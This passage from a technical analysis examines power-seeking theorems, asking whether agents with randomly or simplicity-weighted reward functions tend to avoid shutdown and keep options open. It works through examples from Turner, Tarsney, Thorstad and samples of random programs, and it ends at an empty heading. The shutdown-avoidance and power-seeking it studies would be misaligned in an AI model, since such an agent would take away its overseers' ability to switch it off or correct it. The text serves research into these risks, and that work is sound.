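Turner originally presented the extra length as the same for every environment. His program finds φ by testing every permutation of the states against the theorem's conditions, which requires a description of the environment. He later corrected the claim, because that description counts towards the program's length, so the bound is weaker in more complex environments. He pointed out that if inputs did not count, a short program that copied its input could produce any string. One critic argued that even for a very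 simple environment, the description and the test take well over 100 bits, which would reduce the guaranteed ratio to less than 10^−30.

The search isn't always necessary. For shutdown under the average return, exchanging Off with one other state where the agent could stay is enough. If the environment has 1,000 numbered states, naming two of them takes about 20 bits, which gives a ratio of about one in a million before counting the code that applies the exchange. An arbitrary permutation of 1,000 states can take about 8,500 bits. The bound is therefore stronger when the environment allows a simpler exchange.

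Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for AI forecasts, tried to use the bound to compare power-seeking goals with the goals that designers want. He guessed that the simplest reward function is at least 20 bits simpler than the simplest one that rewards pursuing the training objective. If the simplest power-seeking function were at most 15 bits longer than the simplest function overall, it would be at least 5 bits simpler than the training-objective function and would get at least 32 times the weight.

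Turner replied that the simplest function is probably the constant one, and that other very simple functions probably also make both kinds of action optimal. Permuting a constant function gives the same function, so the argument doesn't produce a power-seeking one. Kokotajlo agreed that he would have to start from the simplest function that does not produce a tie. This change can undo the result. For instance, if that function is 8 bits longer than the constant, the gap shrinks from 20 bits to 12, which is less than the 15 bits an exchange adds.

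Turner has since said that he no longer endorses the speculation that accompanied these results, though he stands by the technical explanations. One reason is that, in practice, a reward signal adjusts a neural network during training, much as a learning rate does, and the trained network need not have the reward as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli's results also cover agents that are not optimal. They rely on retargetability, which means roughly that changing an agent's target changes what it does. Permuting a constant reward leaves it unchanged, so the agent's target stays the same.

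### Tarsney's random agents

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explicitly excludes trivial goals. In its framework, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its expected utility, choosing at random when options tie. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) available.

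Tarsney asks what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would choose, and places three conditions on the distribution that generates it:

- It is symmetric, meaning that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any shuffled version of it.
- It is regular, meaning that every set of utility functions with non-zero volume has non-zero probability.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, meaning that utility functions which give every outcome the same utility have probability zero.

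Tarsney excludes uniform utility functions, the counterpart of constant rewards, because a system without preferences does not seem to be a genuine agent. The results then depend on how the sizes of sets of lotteries are compared.

| The larger set | How often a random agent chooses it over the smaller |
|---|---|
| contains the smaller set and more | more than half the time |
| contains the smaller set in its interior | with probability 1 |
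| contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set | at least half the time |
| contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set in its interior | more than half the time |

Relabelling here means permuting the outcomes, much as the states are permuted to form an orbit. The interior of a set excludes its boundary, so a lottery in the interior can change slightly in any direction and remain in the set.

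Only the result with probability 1 needs the condition on uniform functions. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The original lottery is in the interior of the larger set, so the improved lottery is in that set too. An agent with a uniform utility function values all outcomes equally, so it gains nothing from the shift and chooses between the two sets with equal probability. If uniform functions have probability m, an agent with a randomly drawn utility function chooses the larger set with probability 1 − m/2, which is 70% when m is 0.6.

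The other results still hold if uniform utility functions have positive probability, but with smaller margins. If an agent with non-uniform utilities chooses the more powerful position two thirds of the time, a 60% chance of uniform utilities lowers the overall figure to about 57%. The proof for relabelled copies in the interior also uses non-uniform utility functions, but Tarsney can choose them freely because the proof only requires some region of utility functions with a strict preference.

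A simplicity prior violates all three conditions. Uniform functions have positive probability, since they are among the shortest to write. The prior also fails regularity, because it gives all its probability to computable functions, which together have zero volume. More seriously, it fails symmetry, because utility functions that favour outcomes with short names get more weight than their shuffled versions.

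The loss of symmetry matters only for some comparisons. The cleaning robot can still switch itself off after going to a room, so going there keeps every final outcome of immediate shutdown available and adds others. Tarsney's framework ignores delay, so going to a room is at least as good under any utility function and strictly better under some. The robot therefore chooses a room more than half the time even under a simplicity prior, however the prior weighs the outcomes. But in the five-state example, the agent can't reach Off from the hub. The hub has a relabelled copy of shutdown instead, so the result depends on symmetry, and a simplicity prior with enough weight on Off makes shutdown the more likely choice.

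Tarsney argues that, with some idealisation, an agent that survives could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Survival then always offers a larger set of lotteries than death, and death's only lottery typically lies in the interior of that set. This idealisation leaves out shutdown rewards, which distinguish between being off and running idle. If an agent with such a reward stays on, it can get what it wants only if it can still switch itself off later.

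Fixed-action rewards also fall outside the framework, because its utilities depend only on final outcomes. Tarsney considers agents that care about their own actions and concludes that no goal could then be certain to attract every random agent. The weaker tendencies would probably remain if aversion to power-seeking and attraction to it are equally likely. That condition is another symmetry assumption, which a simplicity prior need not satisfy.

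Even under the three conditions, some choices have no general answer. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each. If one outcome has utility 0 and the rest have utility 1, the first position has an expected utility of 1 and the second 5/6. If one outcome has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, the expected utilities are 1/3 and 1/2. Tarsney uses a case of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. "Avoid this one state" and "reach this one state" are both short rules, so which position a simplicity prior favors can depend on small differences in their lengths.

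### Whether shuffled goals are likely goals

Tarsney concedes that saying how likely an agent is to seek power would require a well-motivated distribution over its goals. Thorstad's objection to the power-seeking theorems also concerns the lack of such a distribution. In the earlier of two papers on the subject, Thorstad distinguishes an internal and an external reading of "most". On the internal reading, the claim is about how a given agent behaves, but an agent acts on its own reward function, and the shuffled versions don't influence it. On the external reading, the claim is that designers or training could easily have produced one of those versions instead. That would make the count relevant, but it needs an argument, because designers don't choose reward functions blindly.

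Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the two values makes robbery the better choice, but this does not show that a decent person could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the values that favour a crime, without making a crime much more likely. Thorstad thinks the same applies to a shutdown-seeking agent that can learn values and has had reasonable training.

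Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may still be hard to specify members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner also suggested that one can often think of a permutation as a way to misspecify a reward. Neither remark shows how often such errors happen, so the theorems establish that many power-seeking versions exist but not how probable they are.

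Thorstad also shows that a count depends on how finely one divides the states. He replaces Off with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, each standing for something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states in which the agent can stay, and all rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the highest final reward in the five-state example lies in Dreamland with probability 8/10, compared with 1/3 for the single Off state. If it is sound to conclude that agents enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it is unsound because the states in Dreamland are too alike to count separately, the original argument from counting states is in doubt too.

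A simplicity prior is less sensitive to this division, because "give reward 1 for being anywhere in Dreamland" can be about as short as "give reward 1 for being in Off". But it does not describe how designers choose reward functions. If swapping Off and A adds 20 bits to a reward function's description, the prior may make the swapped function about a million times less likely than the original. A designer who confuses two similar labels could make that swap far more often than the prior implies, while one who tests the system first might almost never make it.

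## How much probability the shortest rewards can hold

A simplicity prior puts some probability on ties, because a constant reward has a short program. The amount depends on how long that program is compared with all the others, and so on the reference machine. But a few bounds hold on every machine.

### Bounds that hold on every machine

Normalising the weights can only raise them, so a reward function R has a probability of at least 2^−K(R). *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses the same kind of prior for functions on a finite set. The factor that normalises its weights lies between 1 and a constant that depends only on the machine.

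In the five-state example, the zero reward makes going to the hub and shutting down equally good. Its probability is therefore out of reach for the reward functions that make the hub strictly optimal, which gives a cap:

P(hub strictly optimal) ≤ 1 − 2^−K(zero reward)

| Shortest program for the zero reward | Least probability of a tie | Cap on the hub being strictly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
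| 3 bits | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The cap means little unless the program is only a few bits long. However, the raw weight can greatly understate the probability. Suppose the zero reward takes 64 bits, but every program in the language must start with the same 60 bits. Those shared bits lower all weights by the same factor and don't change their ratios, so the zero reward has a probability of at least 1/16, not 2^−64.

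Other degenerate rewards lower the cap further. The shutdown reward makes shutting down strictly optimal, and so does the reward for action x if actions still count in Off. If the zero reward takes 3 bits, the reward for x takes 5 and the shutdown reward takes 6, the cap falls from 87.5% to 82.8%. The hub also gets some probability, because the reward for being in A has a program of some length too. So no simplicity prior over all computable reward functions can make either outcome certain.

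### Many programs and many functions

If coin flips choose a program's bits, every program that computes a reward function adds to that function's probability, whereas K depends only on the length of the shortest one. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of an object with three programs of the shortest length and four that are one bit longer. Together, the seven programs have five times the probability of a single shortest program.

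The coding theorem limits this increase. There is a constant c such that, for every object, all its programs together weigh at most c times as much as the shortest one. The proof shows that an object with a large total weight must also have a short program. It uses a machine that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the weight of the programs that produce each output. Whenever an output's total passes a power of two, the machine reserves a short address for it. In Bédard's illustration, an output with programs of three, five and six bits has a total weight of 11/64 and gets a four-bit address. A universal computer can simulate this machine using a fixed number of extra bits, so those bits and the address together form a short program for the output.

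The constant is the same for every object, so it matters little for long ones. For a reward function whose shortest program is 5 bits long and has a weight of 1/32, a constant of 32 would allow any total probability up to 1.

Different reward functions can also have the same effect. One of Bédard's codes for whole numbers uses one bit for the number 1, three bits each for 2 and 3, five bits each for 4 to 7, and so on. The weights of all the numbers add up to 1. In a language with the instruction "always give n", the reward of 1 at every step would have half the total weight of such constants, so counting all of them together would double the weight. But an instruction "give n in state A" would double the weight of the reward for A in the same way, so the ratio between the two weights would not change.

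Some duplicates do add probability to rewards under which all policies tie. A reward for a state the agent can never reach gives every policy a return of 0. If an environment has 1,000 states and the agent can reach only 100, 900 of the single-state rewards are trivial. These rewards are as short as those for reachable states, and a rule that excludes only constants would not remove them.

The number of states matters less for the zero reward than one might expect. Everitt and colleagues compare functions whose complexity stays below a fixed number of bits however many points there are, as the zero reward's does, with "needle-in-a-haystack" functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere, like single-state rewards. Describing a needle function takes a fixed number of bits plus up to log₂ of the number of points, or about 10 extra bits for 1,000 points and 20 for a million. Each needle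 function gets less probability as the number of points grows, but the number of needle functions grows at the same rate, so together they always keep at least a fixed share.

Adding states therefore doesn't push the probability of the zero reward, or the total probability of the single-state rewards, towards zero. But an arbitrary assignment of 0s and 1s to 1,000 states takes about 1,000 bits to specify, so it has almost no probability.

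One needle can be an exception. Everitt and colleagues use a function that is 1 at the first point in the list. Its complexity stays bounded because "the first point" is a short description at any size. If Off also has a description that stays short, the shutdown reward keeps its share of the probability as the environment grows, while the share of the reward for a typical state shrinks. Fixed shares may still be tiny. Everitt and colleagues warn that a description of 100 bits makes the corresponding constant about 2^−100.

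### Why no share holds on every machine

By the invariance theorem, switching to another reference machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits. For rewards this short, even a small constant can greatly change their shares of the probability.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much the choice of universal machine can change a string's probability. A natural universal machine gives a string of a million random bits a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Another machine could print that string if its program is a single 0, and run the rest of the program on the natural machine if the program begins with 1. This machine is still universal, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

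Replacing the string with a program for the zero reward makes ties more likely than not. Using the reward for A instead makes the hub strictly optimal more than half the time, and using the shutdown reward makes shutting down strictly optimal more than half the time.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, constructs a machine that gives one chosen environment a share close to 1. He does this for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which weights environments in the same way. The machine assigns the program "1" to the chosen environment. Programs that begin with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never halt, and after n + 1 zeros the machine runs an ordinary program. With n = 10, the chosen environment has at least 99.9% of the total weight.

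*The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to the value functions that an AI system might learn. Even if only one of these functions would be catastrophic, one choice of machine makes a catastrophe almost certain and another makes it almost impossible. The post suggests choosing a machine that matches the tendencies of a real training process, but concedes that this is hard. One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that a function learned from a vast amount of data could well be about as complex as the data. If so, the probability of the shortest rewards would matter little, though this objection is about training rather than program length.

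One could reply that these machines are contrived. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter consider ruling them out by requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but they object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

The requirement is also weaker for the shortest rewards. Müller's machine is hard to imitate only because the string it favours is a million random bits long. If it favoured the shutdown reward instead, the natural machine could imitate it using a short rule and the few bits that describe that reward, and Müller's machine could imitate the natural machine using a single extra bit. Any limit loose enough to allow for ordinary differences between languages would therefore admit this machine, even though it gives the shutdown reward more than half the probability.

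Müller tried to determine which computers are natural without choosing a reference computer. He proposed a random walk between computers that imitate one another. Computers that are hard to imitate would come up rarely, and the long-run frequencies would serve as weights. He proved that no such long-run distribution exists for the set of all computers, because there is an endless chain of computers, each imitating the next with a probability that approaches 1, and the walk may follow it forever. Some restricted sets do have a long-run distribution, but using one requires choosing the set.

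Müller also argues that every attempt will leave at least the freedom to rename the objects that the output strings describe. Swapping the names of Off and A is one such renaming, and it is also the operation that produces an orbit. Program length alone therefore can't establish which of the two states has the shorter name. Renaming whole reward functions is more drastic, because it can swap a constant reward with a complicated one.

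Ties can arise even without a trivial reward. Leike and Hutter construct an "indifference prior" for AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about its environment, in the case where it cares about only m steps. They use a machine on which every program starts with m arbitrary bits. When the agent has two actions, the machine reverses its action at each step where the corresponding bit is 1. All strings of m bits are equally likely, so each action is equally likely to be reversed or left unchanged. The agent's choices therefore have no effect on its expected reward, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits and a longer lifetime would require a new machine.

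Leike and Hutter point out that in prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine changes the number of errors by only a constant, because data accumulate and correct the prior. But according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad prior can permanently keep AIXI from behaving optimally, although extra exploration can help. Only data from actual agents or training runs could correct a claim about the share of simple goals that favour power-seeking.

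Theorists sometimes restrict the language instead. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states its results about the simplest explanations of human behaviour only for a "reasonable" computer language. Hibbard proposed using an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length, so that a few short programs could not dominate. For reward functions, a lower limit would remove the shortest program for the zero reward, but longer programs that compute zero would remain.

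### A count in a small language

A language with only eight reward functions makes it possible to calculate every share exactly. Coin flips write its programs, which describe rewards in the five-state example:

- If the first flip is heads, the program is complete and gives the zero reward.
- If the flips are tails and then heads, a third flip chooses between the reward for x and the reward for y.
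- If the first two flips are tails, three more flips choose a state whose reward is 1. Five of the eight outcomes stand for the five states, and the other three mean "flip three times again".

We can call this the zero-first language. The zero reward has weight 1/2, and the two fixed-action rewards have weight 1/8 each. The shortest program for a single-state reward is five bits long and has weight 1/32, but the programs that flip again raise that reward's total weight to 1/20. All the weights add up to 1.

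| Reward | Weight | Optimal at S if actions count in Off | Optimal at S if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 1/2 | both | both |
| taking x | 1/8 | x | y |
| taking y | 1/8 | y | y |
| being in S | 1/20 | both | both |
| being in Off | 1/20 | x | x |
| being in H, A or B | 1/20 each | y | y |

The optimal actions follow from the discounted returns calculated earlier for the five-state example. If actions do not count in Off, the result for the reward for x holds only when γ > 1/2.

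If actions count in Off, the hub is strictly optimal with probability 1/8 + 3/20 = 0.275 and shutting down with probability 1/8 + 1/20 = 0.175. The remaining 0.55 is the probability of a tie, which occurs under the zero reward and the reward for S. The hub's probability is well below the cap of 0.5 set by the zero reward's one-bit program. Counting only the shortest program for each reward would give 0.24 for the hub, 0.17 for shutting down and 0.59 for ties.

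Optimality probabilities, which count each tie for both actions, are 0.825 for the hub and 0.725 for shutting down.

Ties are even more common under the average return. The fixed-action rewards and the reward for H also produce ties, if actions count in Off. The hub is strictly optimal with probability 0.10, shutting down with probability 0.05, and they tie with probability 0.85.

### What each exclusion does

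Suppose we remove the degenerate rewards one kind at a time and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With discounting and actions counting in Off, removing only the zero reward raises the hub's share from 0.275 to 0.55. The reward for S, which now has probability 0.10, still produces a tie. Removing it too raises the hub's share to 0.275/0.45, or about 0.61.

If the fixed-action rewards are also removed, only the rewards for Off, H, A and B are left. Three of these four favour the hub, and its share is 0.75. Removing the shutdown reward as well raises the share to 1, because the remaining rewards all favour the hub.

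The order of removal also affects how important each exclusion looks. If the ties are already gone, removing the shutdown reward but keeping the fixed-action rewards would bring the hub only to 0.69. The reward for x has 2.5 times the weight of the shutdown reward, so it accounts for most of the remaining cases in which shutting down wins.

If actions no longer affect reward in Off and γ > 1/2, the reward for x also favours the hub. The hub is then strictly optimal with probability 0.40 and shutting down with probability 0.05, while ties still have probability 0.55. Excluding ties, the hub's share is 0.89. Removing the fixed-action rewards now lowers that share to 0.75, because both favour the hub, and so weakens the case for power-seeking.

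### Changing the language

In the state-first language, heads on the first flip leads to a single-state reward, tails then heads gives the zero reward, and two tails lead to a fixed-action reward. Each single-state reward now has a weight of 1/10, the zero reward has 1/4, and each fixed-action reward still has 1/8. The zero reward's shortest program is one bit longer than before.

| | Zero-first, actions count in Off | Zero-first, actions do not count | State-first, actions count in Off | State-first, actions do not count |
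|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub strictly optimal | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| Shutting down strictly optimal | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Hub's share without ties | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Also without fixed-action rewards | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Also without the shutdown reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In all four columns the hub is strictly optimal more often than shutting down, and ties have a substantial share. Whether the hub is strictly optimal more than half the time depends on the language and on how Off is treated. Moving a single bit from one kind of reward to another reduces the share of ties by 0.20.

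The 0.75 is the same in every column because both languages describe all five states at equal length, which is also a choice. Suppose the zero-first language used one flip to decide between Off and the other four states, and split the remaining weight equally among those four. The shutdown reward would have weight 1/8, and the other single-state rewards 1/32 each. With actions counting in Off, shutting down would be strictly optimal with probability 0.25 and the hub with probability 0.22. Excluding ties and fixed-action rewards, the hub's share would be 3/7, or 0.43. If actions did not count in Off, the hub would be ahead again, with 0.34 against 0.125 for shutting down.

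When actions count in Off and the language treats x and y alike, the two fixed-action rewards cancel out. Shutting down then beats the hub exactly when the shutdown reward outweighs the rewards for H, A and B together. A description two bits shorter than each of theirs is enough, because it gives the shutdown reward four times the weight of each. With 1,000 states on the hub's side, the description would have to be about 10 bits shorter. An arbitrary name for Off would not be short enough, but a description such as "the process has stopped" might be.

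Both languages leave out every longer rule, so they overstate the share of the degenerate rewards. Suppose a fraction q of the weight in the zero-first language went to longer rules that never tie and make the hub optimal two times in three. If actions count in Off, the hub would then be strictly optimal with probability 0.275(1 − q) + 0.667q. This probability is 0.47 for q = 1/2 and exceeds one half only when the longer rules have more than about 57% of the weight.

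## How often random programs, random networks and people produce trivial goals

The zero-first and state-first languages contain only eight reward functions, and the functions' weights follow from arbitrary choices about the first few coin flips. Sampling from languages built for other purposes is one way to check such calculations. The closest studies sampled whole environments, strings of symbols or yes/no functions, so most provide only indirect evidence about reward functions.

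### Environments that cannot tell agents apart

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence covers infinitely many environments, so a practical test has to select some. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) considered drawing them from a simplicity prior, but estimated that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. Their slides on the same work give the 256 environments with a complexity of at most 8 bits a share of 99.6%.

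These figures seem to come from the formula 1 − 2^−n, which gives 0.94 for n = 4 and 0.996 for n = 8. They also don't fit the number of environments. An environment of at most 8 bits has a weight of at least 1/256, so 256 of them would have a total weight of at least 1, leaving none for longer ones. A machine with exactly one environment of each length would reach 0.996 with only eight environments. The figures illustrate how fast short programs can use up the weight, but they aren't measurements of any particular machine.

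Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that many short environments are useless for a test because every agent does equally well in them. One example is an environment that always outputs the same observation and the same reward, which they call "highly probable" on many reference machines, though they give no estimate. They therefore place two conditions on the environments in their test:

- A deterministic environment is *n-actions reward-sensitive* if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two continuations of equal length, at most n actions long, that give different total rewards.
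- An environment is *balanced* if every reward lies between −1 and 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected total reward of 0.

The first condition means that an agent's actions can always affect its reward within the next n steps. Draughts doesn't meet it, because a player can reach a position in which every move loses, but extra points for holding out longer would fix that. The condition doesn't include the stricter requirement that an agent can always recover from a mistake, because many real environments don't allow it. The second condition rules out environments in which every agent does well or every agent does badly.

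Both conditions can be applied to rewards in the five-state example.

| Reward | Reward-sensitive | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| zero | no | yes |
| 1 at every step | no | no |
| 1 for x and 0 for y, Off included | yes | no |
| 1 for x and −1 for y, Off included | yes | yes |
| being in Off | no | no |
| being in A | no | no |

Reward sensitivity excludes constant rewards, as its designers intended. It also excludes the shutdown reward, because the agent's actions in Off don't change its total reward. The reward for A fails for the same reason, since A is also absorbing. No reward that depends only on the state can pass in an environment with an absorbing state. Fixed-action rewards pass as long as actions still affect the reward in Off, and rescaling also makes them balanced. Filtering reward functions by this condition would remove the power-seeking cases along with the shutdown reward and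 keep the rewards for repeating one action.

Some environments with trivial rewards also count as reward-sensitive. Suppose an agent can stay or move between two rooms, L and M, and gets a shaping reward with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at M. Moving to M gives 9, staying there gives −1, moving back gives −10, and staying in L gives 0. The two actions give different immediate rewards in either room, so the environment is reward-sensitive with n = 1, yet every policy has the same discounted return. The definition doesn't exclude this case because it adds up rewards over a few steps without discounting, and the shaping terms cancel only over the whole future.

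An environment can also be trivial in practice for almost every agent even though its program is long. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one with two actions, in which a single sequence of n actions leads to a complex world and every other sequence leads somewhere very simple. An agent that acts at random finds the complex world with probability 2^−n, or about one in a million when n is 20. They conclude that short programs always look simple, but long ones can look simple too.

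They solved this by building the conditions into the language. In the slides, they mention a Turing-complete class of environments, meaning one that can express any computation, in which every environment is balanced and reward-sensitive, so the share of insensitive environments is zero by construction.

### Programs written one symbol at a time

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a working test whose environments are randomly generated programs. The programs are written in BF, a minimal language with eight instructions that move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, repeat a stretch of code, read input and write output. Legg and Veness added an instruction that puts a random number in the current cell. Each program runs once per step and can read the agent's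 actions. The first number it writes is the reward, and the next is the observation.

A sampler picks symbols at random until it draws the one that ends the program, so long programs are less likely than short ones, as in a simplicity prior based on coin flips. Legg and Veness note a drawback of this method: it gives them the length of one program that computes an environment, but not the environment's complexity.

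Legg and Veness generated 200,000 programs to see what their sampler produces. They cut out pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps or lacked either a read or a write instruction. Almost 40% of the remaining programs had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. They looked through a variety of these programs and found those under 5 symbols not very interesting, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. They also used a sampler that concentrates on the types of program whose results vary most. When they tested one of their learning agents with it, the share of programs with 10 symbols or fewer fell from almost 40% to 20%.

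The discarded programs all give trivial rewards, because a program that never reads the agent's actions can't give a reward that depends on them, and a program that never writes gives no reward at all. Legg and Veness applied the filter before they counted, so their length distribution leaves out most of the trivial programs, and they don't say how many they discarded.

If each of the ten symbols (the eight instructions, the random one and the end symbol) is equally likely, the filter would discard an estimated two thirds of random programs. A program passes only if it contains both a read and a write before the first end symbol. These three symbols are equally likely to first appear in any order, so the end symbol comes last one time in three.

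The same assumption implies that about 30% of the programs that pass have 10 symbols or fewer. The reported share is almost 40%. We would expect it to be higher, since removing pointless code shortens programs.

### What the random programs reward

Vadinský (2018) repeated the AIQ experiments in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The results for the simpler agents agreed well with the original ones, but Vadinský found that the test depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. In a second paper with the same main title, Vadinský sorted a new sample of 200,000 programs by what they do, after the original filter was applied.

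The method starts with a description of a behaviour, such as "the reward is always random". It then lists forms of BF code that produce the behaviour, such as code that writes a random number as the reward without meaningfully changing it. Finally, it turns each form into a text pattern and counts the programs that match. Many pieces of code can have the same effect, so no list of forms is complete, and Vadinský treats most of the shares as rough lower estimates.

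| Behaviour of the program | Estimated share after the filter |
|---|---|
| the reward is always random | 17% |
| the reward always depends trivially on the action | 34% |
| the reward sometimes depends trivially on the action | 11% |
| a certain action starts a certain process | at most 50% |
| the observation is always random | 5% |

Some of these groups overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100%.

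A reward that is always random is trivial, so at least 17% of the rewards are trivial, and the true share is probably somewhat higher. For example, the program `,[-].#` reads the agent's action, counts it down to zero and writes the zero as the reward. Its reward is constant even though it contains both a read and a write, and the published list of behaviours has no entry for constant rewards. About 6% of the programs contain code that resets an action or a random number to zero in this way, but not all of them then write the zero as the reward.

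The programs in this 34% closely resemble fixed-action rewards. A typical one, `,+.#`, adds one to the action's number and writes the result. The reward depends only on the action, so although each action has its own score, the best policy is to repeat the highest-scoring one, as it is under a fixed-action reward.

The two groups together make up about half of the programs that passed the filter. The count can be extended to the whole sample using the estimate that only a third of all programs pass.

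| Kind of reward | Share after the filter | Estimated share of all random programs |
|---|---|---|
| trivial | at least 17% | at least 72% |
| depends only on the action, in a simple way | 34% | 11% |
| everything else | at most 49% | at most 16% |

The last column assumes that all symbols are equally likely and ignores programs that ran too long. Even so, it shows how much a seemingly technical filter can change the share of trivial rewards. That share falls from at least 72% of the programs to a reported 17%, almost entirely because a program must contain two particular symbols.

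Vadinský then wrote a stricter filter that removes more pointless code and rejects programs that the patterns identify as giving only random rewards. The share of always-random rewards fell from 17% to 4%, while the share of rewards that depend trivially on the action rose from 34% to 41%. Most of that rise occurred because removing the random-reward programs increased the share of every other kind. Fixed-action rewards gained weight in the small languages in the same way once the zero reward was removed.

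The agents' scores give a rough check on the 17%. When the reward is random, no agent can do better than chance, which scores 0 in this test. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, reported an average score of 47.5 for 840 configurations of the agent MC-AIXI in episodes of 100,000 steps. If MC-AIXI scored 0 on 17% of the programs, it averaged about 57 on the rest, and cutting the random programs to 4% would raise its overall score by 7.4 points, to about 55. Vadinský's stricter filter raised the average score of the agents tested by 8.7 points in episodes of that length, so the estimate of 17% seems about right.

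The simplest learning agent in the test, Freq, ignores observations and usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, which is enough when the reward depends only on the action. In the 2016 results, the other agents' scores fell as the number of available actions grew, but Freq's did not. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the default of five actions, so the pattern is weak evidence about the rewards themselves. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) applies the test to a newer kind of learning agent.

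### From environments to reward functions

A BF program computes the observation as well as the reward, so a BF environment is not a reward function in a fixed world. It has no separate map of states with a hub or an off switch. The AIQ samples therefore can't show how often a random reward function favours shutdown or keeping options open.

The reason so many programs are trivial does carry over. A program that never reads its input computes a constant. Suppose a language for reward functions has one instruction that reads the current state, another that reads the action, and a symbol that ends the program, all three equally likely. The order in which these three first appear then determines whether a program can depend on the state, the action, both or neither.

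| What the program reads | Probability | Kind of reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | constant |
| the action only | 1/6 | at most a reward for actions |
| the state only | 1/6 | at most a reward for states |
| both | 1/3 | any |

At least a third of the programs give a constant reward, and the true share is higher because a program can read its input and then ignore it. Shutdown rewards and rewards that treat A differently from B can come only from the last two rows.

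The third comes from the design of the language. If the two read instructions were each twice as likely as the end symbol, programs that read nothing would have a probability of 1/5. If each were half as likely, the probability would be 1/2. A language in which every program must name a state before it can end would have no such programs. BF makes its symbols equally likely because that is convenient for sampling, and no fact about goals supports the choice. The AIQ figures show that trivial rewards get a large share in at least one language that nobody designed to favour them. The constructed languages can't show this, but the AIQ figures come from only one language.

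Legg and Veness found much the same results after minor changes to their reference machine, such as a different number of tape symbols. This is evidence about the ranking of agents, which can stay the same even if the share of trivial programs changes a lot. Every agent has the same expected score when the reward is trivial, so these programs reduce the differences between agents without changing their order.

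### Strings from small Turing machines

In *Numerical evaluation of algorithmic complexity for short strings*, Delahaye and Zenil (2012) took a more exhaustive approach and ran every Turing machine with two symbols and up to four states. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A four-state machine's table has eight entries, one for each pairing of state and symbol, and each entry can be any of 18 instructions, 16 that continue and 2 that halt. There are therefore 18⁸, or about 11 billion, four-state machines.

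Each machine starts on a blank tape, and its output is the string it leaves on the cells it visited. A four-state machine that has not halted after 107 steps never will, so the count is exact. About 27% of the machines halt, and the frequency of a string among their outputs is an estimate of its probability under a simplicity prior. Later work with Soler-Toscano extended the method to the roughly 27 trillion machines with five states, stopping each after 500 steps.

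Very short outputs are the most common, and about 41% of all outputs are a single 0 or a single 1. A machine can produce a one-symbol string only by halting on its first step, because every other instruction moves it to another cell. Two of the 18 instructions halt, so 1/9 of all four-state machines do this.

A string can be read as a list of rewards, with one symbol for each state. In the five-state example, five zeros is the zero reward, and a 1 followed by four zeros is a reward for the first state. Strings that repeat one symbol are among the most frequent of their length, which is consistent with the idea that constant rewards are favoured. However, the 41% can't be read as the share of constant rewards, because a one-symbol string describes a world with a single state, where there is nothing to choose. Strings should be compared with others of the same length, and in that comparison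 the most frequent string has a much smaller lead.

Using strings in place of functions also understates the weight of constant rewards. A program that prints 1,000 zeros has to encode the number 1,000 as well as the zero, so the constant string tends to get harder to describe as an environment grows, while the program for the constant function stays the same length. Machines that start on a blank tape also have no input to ignore, and ignoring the input produces most of the constant rewards in the BF samples.

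### Randomly initialised networks

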